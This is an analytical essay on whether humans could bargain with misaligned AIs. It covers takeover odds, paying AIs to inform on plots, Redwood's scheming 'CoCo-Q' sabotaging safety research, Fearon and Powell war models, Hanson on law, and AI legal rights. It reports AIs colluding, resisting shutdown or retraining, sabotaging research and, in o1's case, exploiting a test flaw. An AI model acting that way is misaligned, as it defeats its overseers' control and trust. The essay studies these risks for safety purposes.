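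Promises could matter more for an AI with mixed goals than for one with purely linear goals. Suppose a tiny amount of resources provides half of an AI's maximum utility, and the other half grows linearly with its share of the universe. The AI will prefer the tiny amount to any takeover attempt with less than a 50 percent chance of success. Offering it an extra 1 percent of the universe raises this threshold to 50.5 percent. For a purely linear AI, the same offer raises the threshold from 0 to 1 percent, so it deters only attempts that would almost certainly have failed. If the AI's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the offer lowers the overall chance of a successful takeover by 0.25 percentage points for the mixed AI and 0.005 for the linear one. Finnveden thinks that assuming all chances of success are equally likely overstates the advantage of mixed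 goals, because AIs will probably be fairly sure whether they would succeed or fail.

Developers could try to influence the form of an AI's goals, even if they fail to make it share their own goals. Forethought's *Project Ideas* lists diminishing returns among the traits worth aiming for in case an AI turns out misaligned. Developers would have trouble knowing whether this had worked, since the AI might pretend to want little.

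### Competing with another AI's offer

A takeover isn't the only alternative to H's offer, because A could also pay B for its help. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives a condition for when an AI in B's position sides with humans:

C × W > (T − C) × D + R × (1 − W)

C is how much B values what humans would give it, and R is how much it values the reward from other AIs. W is the chance that humans win even if B works against them, and D is how much B's help would add to that chance. T is how much B values a takeover by other AIs for its own sake.

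Suppose B doesn't care who wins, so T is 0, and its help would add 2 percentage points to humans' chance of winning. If humans would win 80 percent of the time without B, the other AIs have to offer B more than 4.1 times what humans offer to get its help. At 50 percent, the two sides have to offer nearly the same amount. At 20 percent, humans have to offer about 3.6 times as much as the AIs. Defences that raise humans' chance of winning therefore also make their offers more attractive, since B has more reason to accept an offer from the side that will probably be able to deliver on it.

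The competing offers couldn't rise forever. If B can add only 1 percentage point to humans' chance of winning, humans have no reason to offer it more than 1 percent of the future. Even if B could decide the whole contest, it couldn't demand everything, because A and humans could make a deal without it. The proposal doesn't specify where the bidding would end, which fits the earlier finding that no division of a fixed prize among three parties is stable.

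H is in a considerably better position if there are many AIs with different goals. Finnveden notes that if humans and AIs each formed one united coalition, and both had linear returns, every unit one side gained would be a loss to the other. There would be little to trade except ways to avoid destroying everything. Suppose instead that twenty AIs, each with linear returns and caring only about its own share, plan a takeover that has a 60 percent chance of success if nobody informs. They would split the future equally, so each expects 3 percent of it. H would have to give up more than 60 percent of the future to outbid the plot for all twenty, but it could offer 4 percent to the first informer. The AIs couldn't match this by promising more to whoever was most tempted, because they wouldn't know who that was and couldn't raise everyone's share.

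Staying silent is also risky when others might inform. If each AI thinks every other AI has an independent 5 percent chance of informing, the chance that all nineteen others stay silent is 38 percent. This lowers each AI's expected share from the plot from 3 percent to 1.1 percent. With two AIs and the same 60 percent chance of success, each would expect 30 percent, so humans would have to offer an informer ten times what they would at 3 percent. Davidson's point is therefore much stronger for twenty AIs than for the three-party case.

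Offering an AI rewards for informing on another AI is less likely to work if the AIs have similar training and so tend to make the same choice, or if they can watch each other for signs of betrayal. Such rewards also give an AI a reason to make false accusations, so humans would need evidence to tell true reports from false ones.

### Deals with AIs too weak to take over

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs that come before the dangerous ones. It describes an imaginary AI, CoCo-Q, that secretly wants power but knows it can't get it. CoCo-Q does most of its work well but occasionally sabotages safety research. Nobody discovers its misalignment, so the company releases a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over. The company might have prevented this by paying CoCo-Q to reveal what it was doing.

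An AI like CoCo-Q has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, either itself or through a successor that shares its goals. Even if it values each additional share of control equally, an offer of slightly more than 1 percent could be enough if it trusts that the offer will be honored. It could hope that a later AI will reward it for its help, but that AI doesn't exist yet and can't negotiate. Redwood Research compares CoCo-Q to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful, which has worked out for some traitors but not others.

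CoCo-Q might also expect its successor to have the same goals. Developers can make this less likely by changing the training data or other parts of the training process between generations. CoCo-Q could try to shape the successor's goals itself, but it would have to work in secret, and its developers failed at the same task while working openly.

In return for payment, the AI would stop sabotaging research, describe the security weaknesses it knows about, and reveal any signals that copies of it use to collude. The company would put money into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The trustees could spend some of the money right away on harmless things the AI wants, but they would invest most of it until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This arrangement wouldn't suit an AI that strongly prefers to be paid now.

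*Let's compensate misaligned AIs* also describes a big difference between early and late AIs. An AI at about human level that can't take over even with the help of every other existing AI would probably find it easier to make deals with humans than with unknown future AIs. Two AIs well above human level that could take over together would be more likely to choose each other, since they might understand each other's decisions and have ways to make commitments that humans can't use. Finnveden's doubts about deals mostly concern these later AIs, so they don't count strongly against the Redwood Research proposal.

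### Why an AI might not believe the offer

An AI has good reasons to distrust its developer. The developer controls almost everything it sees, can erase its memory and can run the same negotiation again. Researchers also regularly put AIs in fictional situations to see how they behave, so a generous offer may look like another test. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, says that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, and that AIs will be wary as a result.

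If an AI tells its developer that it is misaligned and the negotiation then fails, the developer keeps that information, while the AI by default forgets that it revealed it. Deals between AIs don't have exactly this problem, because an AI that is lied to by another can at least remember the lie. Redwood Research suggests that companies address this by promising to pay an AI just for coming forward. Even a successful deal could be bad for the AI if its developer then retrains it or decides not to release it.

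Finnveden is more hopeful because an AI capable enough to be dangerous will probably also be good at spotting fakes. A company could actually arrange a small favour and show the AI the emails and videos, which might be easier than faking them convincingly. One of his readers objected that a dangerous AI could also use a deal to improve its chances of taking over, for example by asking for scientific simulations that it secretly needed. If so, humans should be most careful about what they give to the AIs that are best able to trust them.

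Larger promises are harder to believe. Courts can make a foundation keep to its purpose today, but a company can't guarantee who will control the world's resources decades from now. Another reader worried that such promises could even damage human credibility, since companies can't come close to guaranteeing them. Perhaps for similar reasons, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon.

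Finnveden and two collaborators at Forethought, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, have proposed that AI companies adopt formal honesty policies. A company would attach an "honest" tag to real offers and compensate AIs that it had deceived in safety tests. This would help only if the company never misused the tag, which would rule out any test that relied on misusing it.

Humans would also have to choose a fair price. Finnveden suggests, among other options, paying an AI enough that it doesn't regret having helped. But an AI with scruples about hurting people needs less to make helping worthwhile, so it would be paid less than an AI that would happily destroy humanity. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* considers paying in proportion to results, so that an AI that cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points would get 5 percent of the future. H would gain from such a deal if it couldn't get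 the help for less, though voters might find the price hard to accept.

### Offers made so far

Researchers have already made a small deal with an AI and paid for it. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested ways to stop Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, from misleading experimenters about tasks it didn't want to do. They let it object to a task, and in some versions they also offered to donate to causes of its choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. But the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to bring its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

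This suggests that being able to object mattered more than payment. It is weak evidence about whether an AI would betray other AIs, since Claude had no rival offer and no plot to reveal. It does give later AIs a real example of humans paying what they promised. A more recent proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, seeks funding to offer deals to current models with known problems, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and see whether they admit to those problems. It has no results yet.

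Offers could also backfire. If a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed, the AI might scheme and save the evidence to sell. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that an AI may also be unable to prove that its confession is true. Such a confession might not persuade anyone who doubted the danger.

Finnveden roughly estimates that an ambitious programme, in which a leading company promised 10 percent of its shares for payments to AIs, might reduce the risk of a takeover by about 0.14 percentage points, from around 20 percent. The figure is low partly because he thinks it unlikely that AIs will be misaligned and hide it. He also halves the benefit because some AI might cooperate anyway. If ten AIs each have a 50 percent chance of helping without payment, at least one almost certainly will. But if three AIs each have a 20 percent chance,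 the chance that at least one helps is 49 percent, and payments that raised each AI's chance to 35 percent would increase this to 73 percent. He warns against taking the estimate at face value, and it is mainly useful for showing where an offer would matter most.

### Whether an AI would keep its side

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to deals in which humans let an AI become superintelligent in return for a promised share of the universe. They think humans keep promises partly because evolution gave them feelings about honour, which AI training is unlikely to reproduce. They also think the AI would have no practical reason to keep its promise, because nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it.

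A sincere promise from an AI wouldn't be enough, because humans couldn't tell it from a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the car is at least 80 percent likely to work. But if sellers can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones. Needing a car doesn't help the buyer, and neither does a long list of assurances. Ruthenis made a similar objection to GideonF's proposal in the LessWrong discussion. He said that humans could ask the AI for tools to check its promise, but that a superintelligence would give them tools that didn't really work.

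Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people. They doubt that these deals would bind a later, smarter version, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. They also think humans should never make an AI a promise they don't intend to keep, including the false offers of money some users have made to ChatGPT to get better answers.

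Their objection is convincing for deals in which H gives up power first and the AI keeps its side later. It applies less to the Redwood Research proposal, where the AI helps first and humans pay later, so the AI bears most of the risk of not being paid. If CoCo-Q reports a security hole, engineers can confirm it exists before the company pays. The company still has to trust CoCo-Q about things it can't check yet, such as whether CoCo-Q is holding back its best research ideas. But CoCo-Q gets the rest of its payment only if humans stay in control, which gives it a reason not to help a later AI take over.

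This protection depends on H remaining strong after the deal. As in the earlier contest over a fixed prize, a partner stronger than H could take what it wants once the two had beaten A. If B is weaker than H when B informs, H can still enforce the terms. H gains most by making its offers early, while it is still stronger than any AI it might make a deal with.

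## Whether trading with humans pays better than taking from them

A reward for informing pays for only one act of help. Humans would be safer if AIs always gained more by trading with them than by taking their land, power stations and factories. Economists argue that two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, an idea called comparative advantage. Some people conclude that AIs will always have a use for humans.

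### Gains from trade between unequal partners

Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or carry out 50 repairs in a day, while a human can make 1 design or carry out 2 repairs. The AI is far better at both. But in the time it takes to do one repair, the AI could make 2 designs, while the human could make only half a design in the time they need for a repair. Economists therefore say that the human has a comparative advantage in repairs.

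If the AI gives the human one design per repair, the human can do 2 repairs in a day and get 2 designs, twice as many as the human could have made alone. The AI gives up 2 designs but saves enough time to make 4, so it gains 2 designs for each day the human works. Any rate between half a design and 2 designs per repair leaves both better off.

This argument assumes that both sides keep what they have whether or not they trade. The human needs land and energy to live. If the AI could use that land and energy to run hardware that makes 3 designs a day, it would gain 3 designs a day by taking them and only 2 by trading. The AI would then gain more by taking, unless it loses more than 1 design a day to things like guards, damage or retaliation.

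The human could respond by working for less. At 0.4 designs per repair, the AI gains 3.2 designs a day from trade, so it does better to leave the human alone. The human gets 0.8 designs for a day's work, less than the 1 design the human could make alone if nobody threatened to take the land. The AI prefers trade at this price only because 2 repairs are worth 4 designs to it and the land is worth 3. If the land could support hardware that makes 5 designs a day, the AI would do better to take it even if the human worked for free. And if the AI learned to do 200 repairs a day, it would give up half a design for each repair, the same as the human, and neither would gain from trade.

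Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts the theorem of comparative advantage and works through an example with two countries that make hot dogs and buns, but he objects to what people infer from it. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after cars arrived, but it didn't always pay to feed them. European settlers could trade with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online essay, also uses the horse example to distinguish what the theorem proves from what it leaves open.

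Yudkowsky is mainly answering the hope that superintelligences will spare Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of the light if it left a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Offering Arnault a cookie in exchange wouldn't help unless he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

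The comparison with Arnault is a good answer to anyone who expects wealth alone to make someone generous. It works less well as a guide to whether an AI would take from humans, because Arnault doesn't seize $77 from strangers either. The trouble would outweigh the gain. A very small gain is worth taking only if taking it is almost effortless. That might be true for an AI that can enclose the Sun, but A and B would not start out with that ability.

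### What ants could sell

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, in *We don't trade with ants* (2023), argues that they are wrong about why. Ants could do many jobs that humans would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or looking for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if it is sugar. Grace guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire them, and that they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria in a day. Humans can't force ants to do this work and can only kill them and take their dirt.

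Grace thinks the main obstacle to trade between humans and ants is communication. Humans can't tell ants what they want done or what they would offer in return, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AIs and humans don't face this obstacle because they can talk to each other. A deal also needn't involve difficult concepts. If humans could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both would gain.

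She concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AIs may eventually do everything humans can. AIs might even want to trade with ants for longer than with humans. But she points out that AIs could become very powerful well before they can do every human job, and humans might remain useful for many niche tasks in the meantime.

Her argument removes one reason to expect no trade, but it does little to show how much humans would get. Once humans had no useful skills left to offer, the remaining deal would be the one with the honey, in which the weaker side gets something for moving out of the way. Such a deal could save A and B the effort of removing humans by force. Humans would survive but lose the place where they lived, and the AIs would owe them no more than the resources it would have taken to drive them out.

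### Wages that do not cover food

Even if A and B trade with humans, the humans might not earn enough to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges that two centuries of automation have raised average wages without causing lasting mass unemployment, but argues that AGI might break this pattern. He defines AGI as technology that can substitute for human workers in every labour task, which no earlier machine could do.

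The danger comes from adding a huge number of AI workers to an economy whose land, energy and other inputs grow more slowly. Suppose output rises with the 0.7 power of total labour, human and AI together, and everything else stays fixed. What one more worker adds, and so the wage, then varies with

labour^(−0.3)

In this model, if AIs increase the supply of labour a thousandfold, a wage of $100 a day falls to about $13. But if land, energy and machines also increase a thousandfold, the wage doesn't fall at all. The prediction therefore depends on whether AIs can expand those inputs nearly as fast as they can copy themselves. Land on Earth is the hardest to expand, and humans need it for food.

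Restrepo (2025) is less pessimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power that could do the same job. In his model, average wages stay above their level before AGI, although labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Each person still adds as much to output as before, even with more AIs, because output grows in proportion to computing power and labour. Barnett's worry would still apply if humans and computers had to compete for scarce land or energy.

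Wages could also fall late and suddenly. As long as one essential task still needs people, automating everything else makes human labor relatively scarcer and can push wages up. Rising wages would then be poor evidence that humans have a secure place in the economy.

Low wages alone wouldn't starve people who own property. In the three-party example, H has 60 of the 100 units and could live on rent even if nobody wanted its labour. But A and B would then be paying H only for permission to use its land and power stations, which would give them an obvious reason to consider using these without permission. People who own nothing but their labour would be in the most danger, even if humanity as a whole stayed rich.

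### What the cost of war lets humans keep

An AI could have no use for human labour and still leave humans some property, because taking it would use a lot of resources. The political scientist James Fearon developed the standard model of such cases in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the puzzle that wars destroy things both sides want. Two sides that agree on the likely result of a war can both do better by dividing what they want than by fighting over it, as in the earlier example of a merger between A and B.

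To apply this to AIs and humans, let A and B act as one side for now, and let the prize be everything that the three parties own. Suppose the AIs would win a war with probability 0.9, and war would cost them 0.05 of the prize and humans 0.10. The AIs expect 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from fighting, so they prefer a deal only if humans keep less than 0.15. Humans expect 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, so they prefer any deal that leaves them something. The bargaining range is therefore the set of deals in which humans keep between 0 and 0.15 of the prize.

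The table shows how this range changes with the AIs' chance of winning when the costs stay the same.

| AIs' chance of winning | Least humans would accept | Most the AIs would leave them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.06 |

Peace can still be bad for humans. H starts with 60 of the 100 units, and at a chance of 0.9 it would have to give up between 45 and 60 of them to avoid war. In a simple version of the model, the side that can make a final offer gets everything that peace saves, so H would keep 15 units if it made the final offer and none if the AIs did. According to earlier sections, A and B can negotiate faster and commit more easily than H, which suggests that H would usually end up near the bottom of that range.

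The losses from war also depend on the size of the prize, because Fearon measures them relative to what the two sides are fighting over. A war that ruined half the world's factories would be a heavy loss in a fight over Earth, but a tiny one if the winner got the resources of the whole solar system. As the AIs' relative losses approach zero, the largest share that humans can keep approaches their chance of winning, which is 1 percent if the AIs win 99 percent of the time. One percent of the solar system would still be far more than humans own now, if the AIs kept to the agreement.

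### Why a growing advantage undermines the bargain

In the model, a deal exists, but A and B also have to keep it. If their chance of winning rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the most they would leave humans falls from 0.15 to 0.06. A treaty that gives humans 0.15 would then be worth less to A and B than a war, so they could demand new terms, and humans can foresee this when they sign.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell shows when this problem makes a peaceful deal impossible. Suppose the AIs have a 0.5 chance of winning a war against humans today and will soon have a 0.9 chance. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal in which humans keep 0.45 of what is at stake, since after losses from fighting, humans expect only 0.40 from war and the AIs only 0.45. But after the change, the AIs could get 0.85 by fighting, so humans can count on at most 0.15 and do better to fight now. The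 AIs could hand over everything they own until the change, but that wouldn't help much if the change comes soon.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when

shift in power > what both sides save by not fighting

In the example, the shift is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40, which is more than the 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 that peace saves. War can therefore follow without anyone being mistaken or malicious. Fearon adds that the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

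When the AIs' chance of winning a war rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the shift is only 0.09, and humans already have nothing to gain from fighting, so they would probably accept a treaty they don't trust. The danger of a preventive war is greatest earlier, while humans still have a good chance of winning and can see that this chance won't last. Redwood Research advises making deals early, but the period when humans can best enforce an agreement is also when they have the most reason to attack.

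A slow shift in power is less likely to cause war. If the AIs' chance of winning rose by 0.05 at a time, each step would be smaller than the saving from peace, and the two sides could adjust their agreement after every step. But as the AIs' chance rose from 0.5 to 0.99, the most that humans could keep would still fall from 0.55 to 0.06, even without a war. Slowing AI progress can therefore prevent a war, but only a limit on how strong the AIs become protects what humans own.

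Some concessions shift the balance of power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it couldn't trust Stalin not to use them to demand more. War followed. Similarly, if H gives A control of a power station in return for peace, A becomes better able to win a war and can ask for another station.

A rising power can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own strength. A could agree to a cap on its computing power, which humans could check by counting chips. The cap would be less reliable if A could become more capable on the same hardware. Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power, when keeping the peace would require each side to spend money guarding against the other forever. Suppose the AIs have a 0.99 chance of winning and would have to spend 0.02 of the prize on protection against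 human sabotage. The most they would leave humans then falls from 0.06 to 0.04 of the prize, because a war would end that expense.

### Goldstein on war between AIs and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AIs that have conflicting goals with humanity, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out vastly stronger AIs because they would have no need to bargain with humans. For the AIs he does consider, he thinks three causes of war are unusually likely.

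One cause is a lack of information. As with the merger, a deal is possible only if both sides roughly agree on who would win. In the example with a 0.9 chance, the bargaining range disappears if humans overestimate their own chance by more than 0.15, the total cost of war. Goldstein expects larger errors because test scores for AIs don't translate into odds of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and even an AI's developers don't understand how it reaches its decisions. He also expects many people to assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool, and so to put their own chance of winning near 1.

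The AIs might know more than humans about who would win a conflict, but have reasons not to share it. Fearon gives the example of the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing the plans that gave it that chance. Similarly, an AI that proved it could disable the electricity grid would show humans which weakness to repair.

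Goldstein's second cause is a shift in power. He gives three reasons to expect a large one: AIs improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may help improve themselves. The last two are the most dangerous in Powell's terms because they could produce a big change before anyone can renegotiate. Goldstein adds that humans and AIs would probably disagree about the off-switch and about an AI's right to improve itself. A compromise on either would also shift power, so it would be as hard to reach as a compromise between Finland and Stalin was.

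The third cause is a lack of focal points, which are obvious places to stop that both sides recognize without agreeing on them. Rival armies may halt at a river, spare civilians or avoid nuclear weapons because each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to, but not otherwise.

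He argues that humans and AIs have too little in common to find such limits. AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the AIs sparing theirs. AI data centres may be in human cities, so even a careful attack on them could kill many people. Biological weapons would harm humans butlikely not AIs.

This third cause explains why a war would begin less well than the other two do, since it mostly concerns how far a war would spread. Fearon also doubts that a small number of parties would get stuck in this kind of game, because they could talk. Grace's point about communication supports him, since AIs and humans could announce limits in plain language even if no river marks them. Goldstein himself mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's old proposal to publish price lists, which would match each human city to a particular computing cluster. He also suggests better measurement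 of what AIs can do, a cap on how fast they improve, and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. Finally, he recommends more trade, supported by legal rights for AIs, because trading partners lose more in a war.

### What a second AI changes

So far A and B have acted as one side. If they are rivals, the threat from B may increase what A would lose by attacking H, even if B doesn't care about H. Suppose A, fighting alone, would have a 0.9 chance of beating H. The prize is everything A and H own. If B stays out, A's losses from fighting equal 0.05 of the prize, so A expects 0.85 from war and H can keep up to 0.15. But B might attack A while it is weak from the fighting. If that risk raises A's expected losses to 0.20, A expects only 0.70 from war, and H can keep up to 0.30.

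B could also join A. If this raises their chance of winning to 0.99 and their joint cost is 0.05, H can keep at most 0.06. A and B together expect 0.94, which is 0.24 more than A expects when B is a threat, so A can offer B up to 0.24 to change sides. H would lose the same amount (0.30 − 0.06), so it could offer B just as much to remain a threat to A. This assumes that H gets the best possible deal each time. If it gets less, A can offer B more than H can. If the two offers are equal, B will choose the one it trusts more, which gives A an advantage if the AIs can read each other's code.

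Goldstein's causes of war also affect relations between A and B, though not equally. The two AIs may be able to estimate each other's strength better than humans can, and they have similar things to protect, such as chips and data centres, so they could find limits that both would respect. One of his remedies is to make AIs that think in very different ways, because they would find it harder to act together. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because nobody wants to go first. A and B would face the same problem in attacking H if the one that led the attack suffered most of the damage while the other shared in the gains.

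Power shifts are the cause most likely to divide the AIs. If B is about to make a sudden advance, A has the same reason to attack B early that humans had in Powell's example. Taking H's property could also shift power, because the 60 units include power stations and factories that would make whichever AI took them much stronger than the other. Each AI might rather leave them with H than let its rival have them, as rival states sometimes tolerate a weak country between them.

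The two AIs would also keep the balance between them if they divided H's property equally. Fearon describes a practice he calls compensation, in which European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, and sometimes did, to give those rivals less reason for a preventive war. It was meant to keep the peace between strong states, and Poland's neighbours practised it when they divided Poland. H is safer if its property is hard to split evenly, for example because one region has most of the chip factories, or if neither AI can check what the other has taken.

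### Mutual dependence and avoidance

More hopeful models assume that AIs and humans would need each other too much to fight. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting, both sides get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim 0. But if A can't run its data centres without human technicians, and humans can't run their economy without A, a successful attack might be worth only 2 to either side. A side that expects the other to leave it alone would then do better to do the same and get 3.

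Fear could still cause a war. Let *r* be the chance that the other side attacks. Leaving it alone is worth 3(1 − *r*), and attacking is worth 2(1 − *r*) + *r*, so peace is better only if *r* is below one half. For peace to hold, each side also has to depend on the other. If A would get 4 from a successful attack while humans would get 2, A attacks whatever humans do. Humans can predict this, so they attack too, although they would have preferred peace.

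This is a reasonable model of the near future, since AIs now rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs. But that reliance only gives A a reason to wait, and A can use the time to build robots that do the technicians' work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* already suggested that the value of cooperating with humans disappears as AIs stop depending on them. Meanwhile, humans may come to depend more on AIs. An AI's dependence on humans also protects some people better than others, because an AI that needs engineers and miners has no similar reason to feed everyone else.

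Another hope is that AIs would avoid humans altogether, one of the outcomes in *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* An AI with modest wants might settle in a desert or in space, where humans would have trouble reaching it. In the bargaining model, this makes sense if the AI would lose fewer resources by moving than by fighting and the new place is nearly as good.

Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He says developers earn more from AIs that keep trying when a problem is hard. His example is OpenAI's o1, which had to break into a computer as part of a 2024 security test. The computer failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 searched the network, found another mistake in the setup and used it to start a new copy of the computer that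 output the answer.

Yudkowsky's point about developers is strong, because one contented AI doesn't stop them from building the next one. The o1 episode is weaker evidence, because the model persisted at an assigned task but didn't go on to gather resources for its own purposes. An AI could work hard on every task and still want nothing once the task was over. Yudkowsky expects a complicated AI to have at least some goals that more energy would always help it meet a little better, but the episode doesn't test this prediction about training.

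The more AIs there are, the less likely it is that all of them will leave Earth alone. If each of twenty AIs had an independent 90 percent chance of being content to leave it alone, there would be only a 12 percent chance that all twenty were. The content AIs might restrain the rest, since an AI that took Earth's factories could threaten them next, but they could also do so by taking the factories themselves first.

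## Whether laws made among AIs would protect humans

A pensioner can keep a house that her younger neighbours could easily take by force. She may have no work to offer them, but they want the law to protect their own houses, and the same law protects hers. Some writers think the law could protect humans among powerful AIs in the same way. H would keep its 60 units because A and B need property rights themselves and would damage those rights by robbing H.

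### The argument from shared law

The economist Robin Hanson makes this case in *Prefer Law to Values* by asking what people would look for if they had to move to another country. They would want a place where they could earn a living and buy what they liked cheaply, without much fear of theft or violence. They would care much less about how the inhabitants answered surveys about their values. Hanson thinks that once AIs are vastly more capable than people, humans will be like retirees choosing a new country, who have few skills to sell and mainly need others to respect their property. He expects the AIs' world to be so rich that humans' "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable place in it, though not a central one.

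This depends on the AIs using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. The argument that they would do so has four steps:

1. AIs with different goals need property and contracts to deal with each other.
2. Human law already provides both, and under it humans own nearly everything.
3. If AIs broke this law against humans, they could rely on it less among themselves.
4. They would lose more from this than they would gain by taking what humans own, so they would keep the law for everyone.

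Barnett likewise argues that AIs would have no need to seize anything, because they could take jobs and spend their wages on whatever they wanted. He expects them to inherit human legal traditions and to see their practical use. He points out that people don't regularly take everything from retirees or small countries, although both are weak. A critic replied that one AI's theft would hardly change whether others respected property, so each AI would steal and leave the others to uphold the law. Barnett answered that police and courts can deal with a lone thief. He said that taking all humans' property would be a joint decision, like a country's decision to take everything from people over 90, and that the AIs would consider how it might affect them later.

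That is a fair answer to the critic, but retired people are weak evidence for the argument. They vote, they have families, people sympathize with them, and nearly everyone expects to become one of them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an online essay about Hanson's proposal, notes that such cases can't show how much protection the law provides on its own. It suggests looking at people the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. It tentatively concludes that law usually leaves even these groups much better off than they would be without it.

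The first two steps are plausible if there are many AIs that don't fully trust each other. A and B would have less use for courts if they could inspect each other's code or merge. Using existing law would save them from negotiating every rule from scratch, but they could keep all the rules and change only the list of owners. Whether humans are safe therefore depends mostly on the third step.

Even perfect respect for property wouldn't protect humans from high prices. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers the fear that richer neighbours will outbid one's descendants for scarce goods such as houses with a sea view. Suppose the AIs' 40 units grow to 400 while H still has 60. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on a scarce good, H's share of it falls from 60 percent to 13 percent. People who already own the good can keep it, but others have to buy it at the new price.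 Hanson notes that this problem is smaller when the richer neighbours want different things, so in this respect humans might be better off with AIs whose tastes are very different from their own.

### Why Salib and Goldstein would give AIs rights

Under present law, A and B couldn't be Hanson's law-abiding neighbours because they are someone's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this legal status makes a war between humans and AIs more likely. They consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. A company would rather run an AI that shares 80 percent of its goals than one that shares 40 percent, so it has a reason to shut down or retrain the second. That AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and eventually the army will support the company.

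Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and a single AI player. In their model, attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down an AI counts as an attack. The payoffs are as follows.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

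This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with attacking in place of defecting, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Each side also wants to strike early and destroy the other completely, since a victim that survives could retaliate.

Threatening the AI with punishment would make little difference, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help more. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them, but this right moves 1,500 of the 5,000 from humans to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI from rebelling, leaving them with less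 than 3,000. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that took so much from them.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that benefit both sides. AIs could make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could contract to sell a vaccine design for computing time, and take the buyer to court if the computing time never arrived. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, and if it couldn't sue, people could threaten to damage it unless it accepted bad terms. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from breaking the law.

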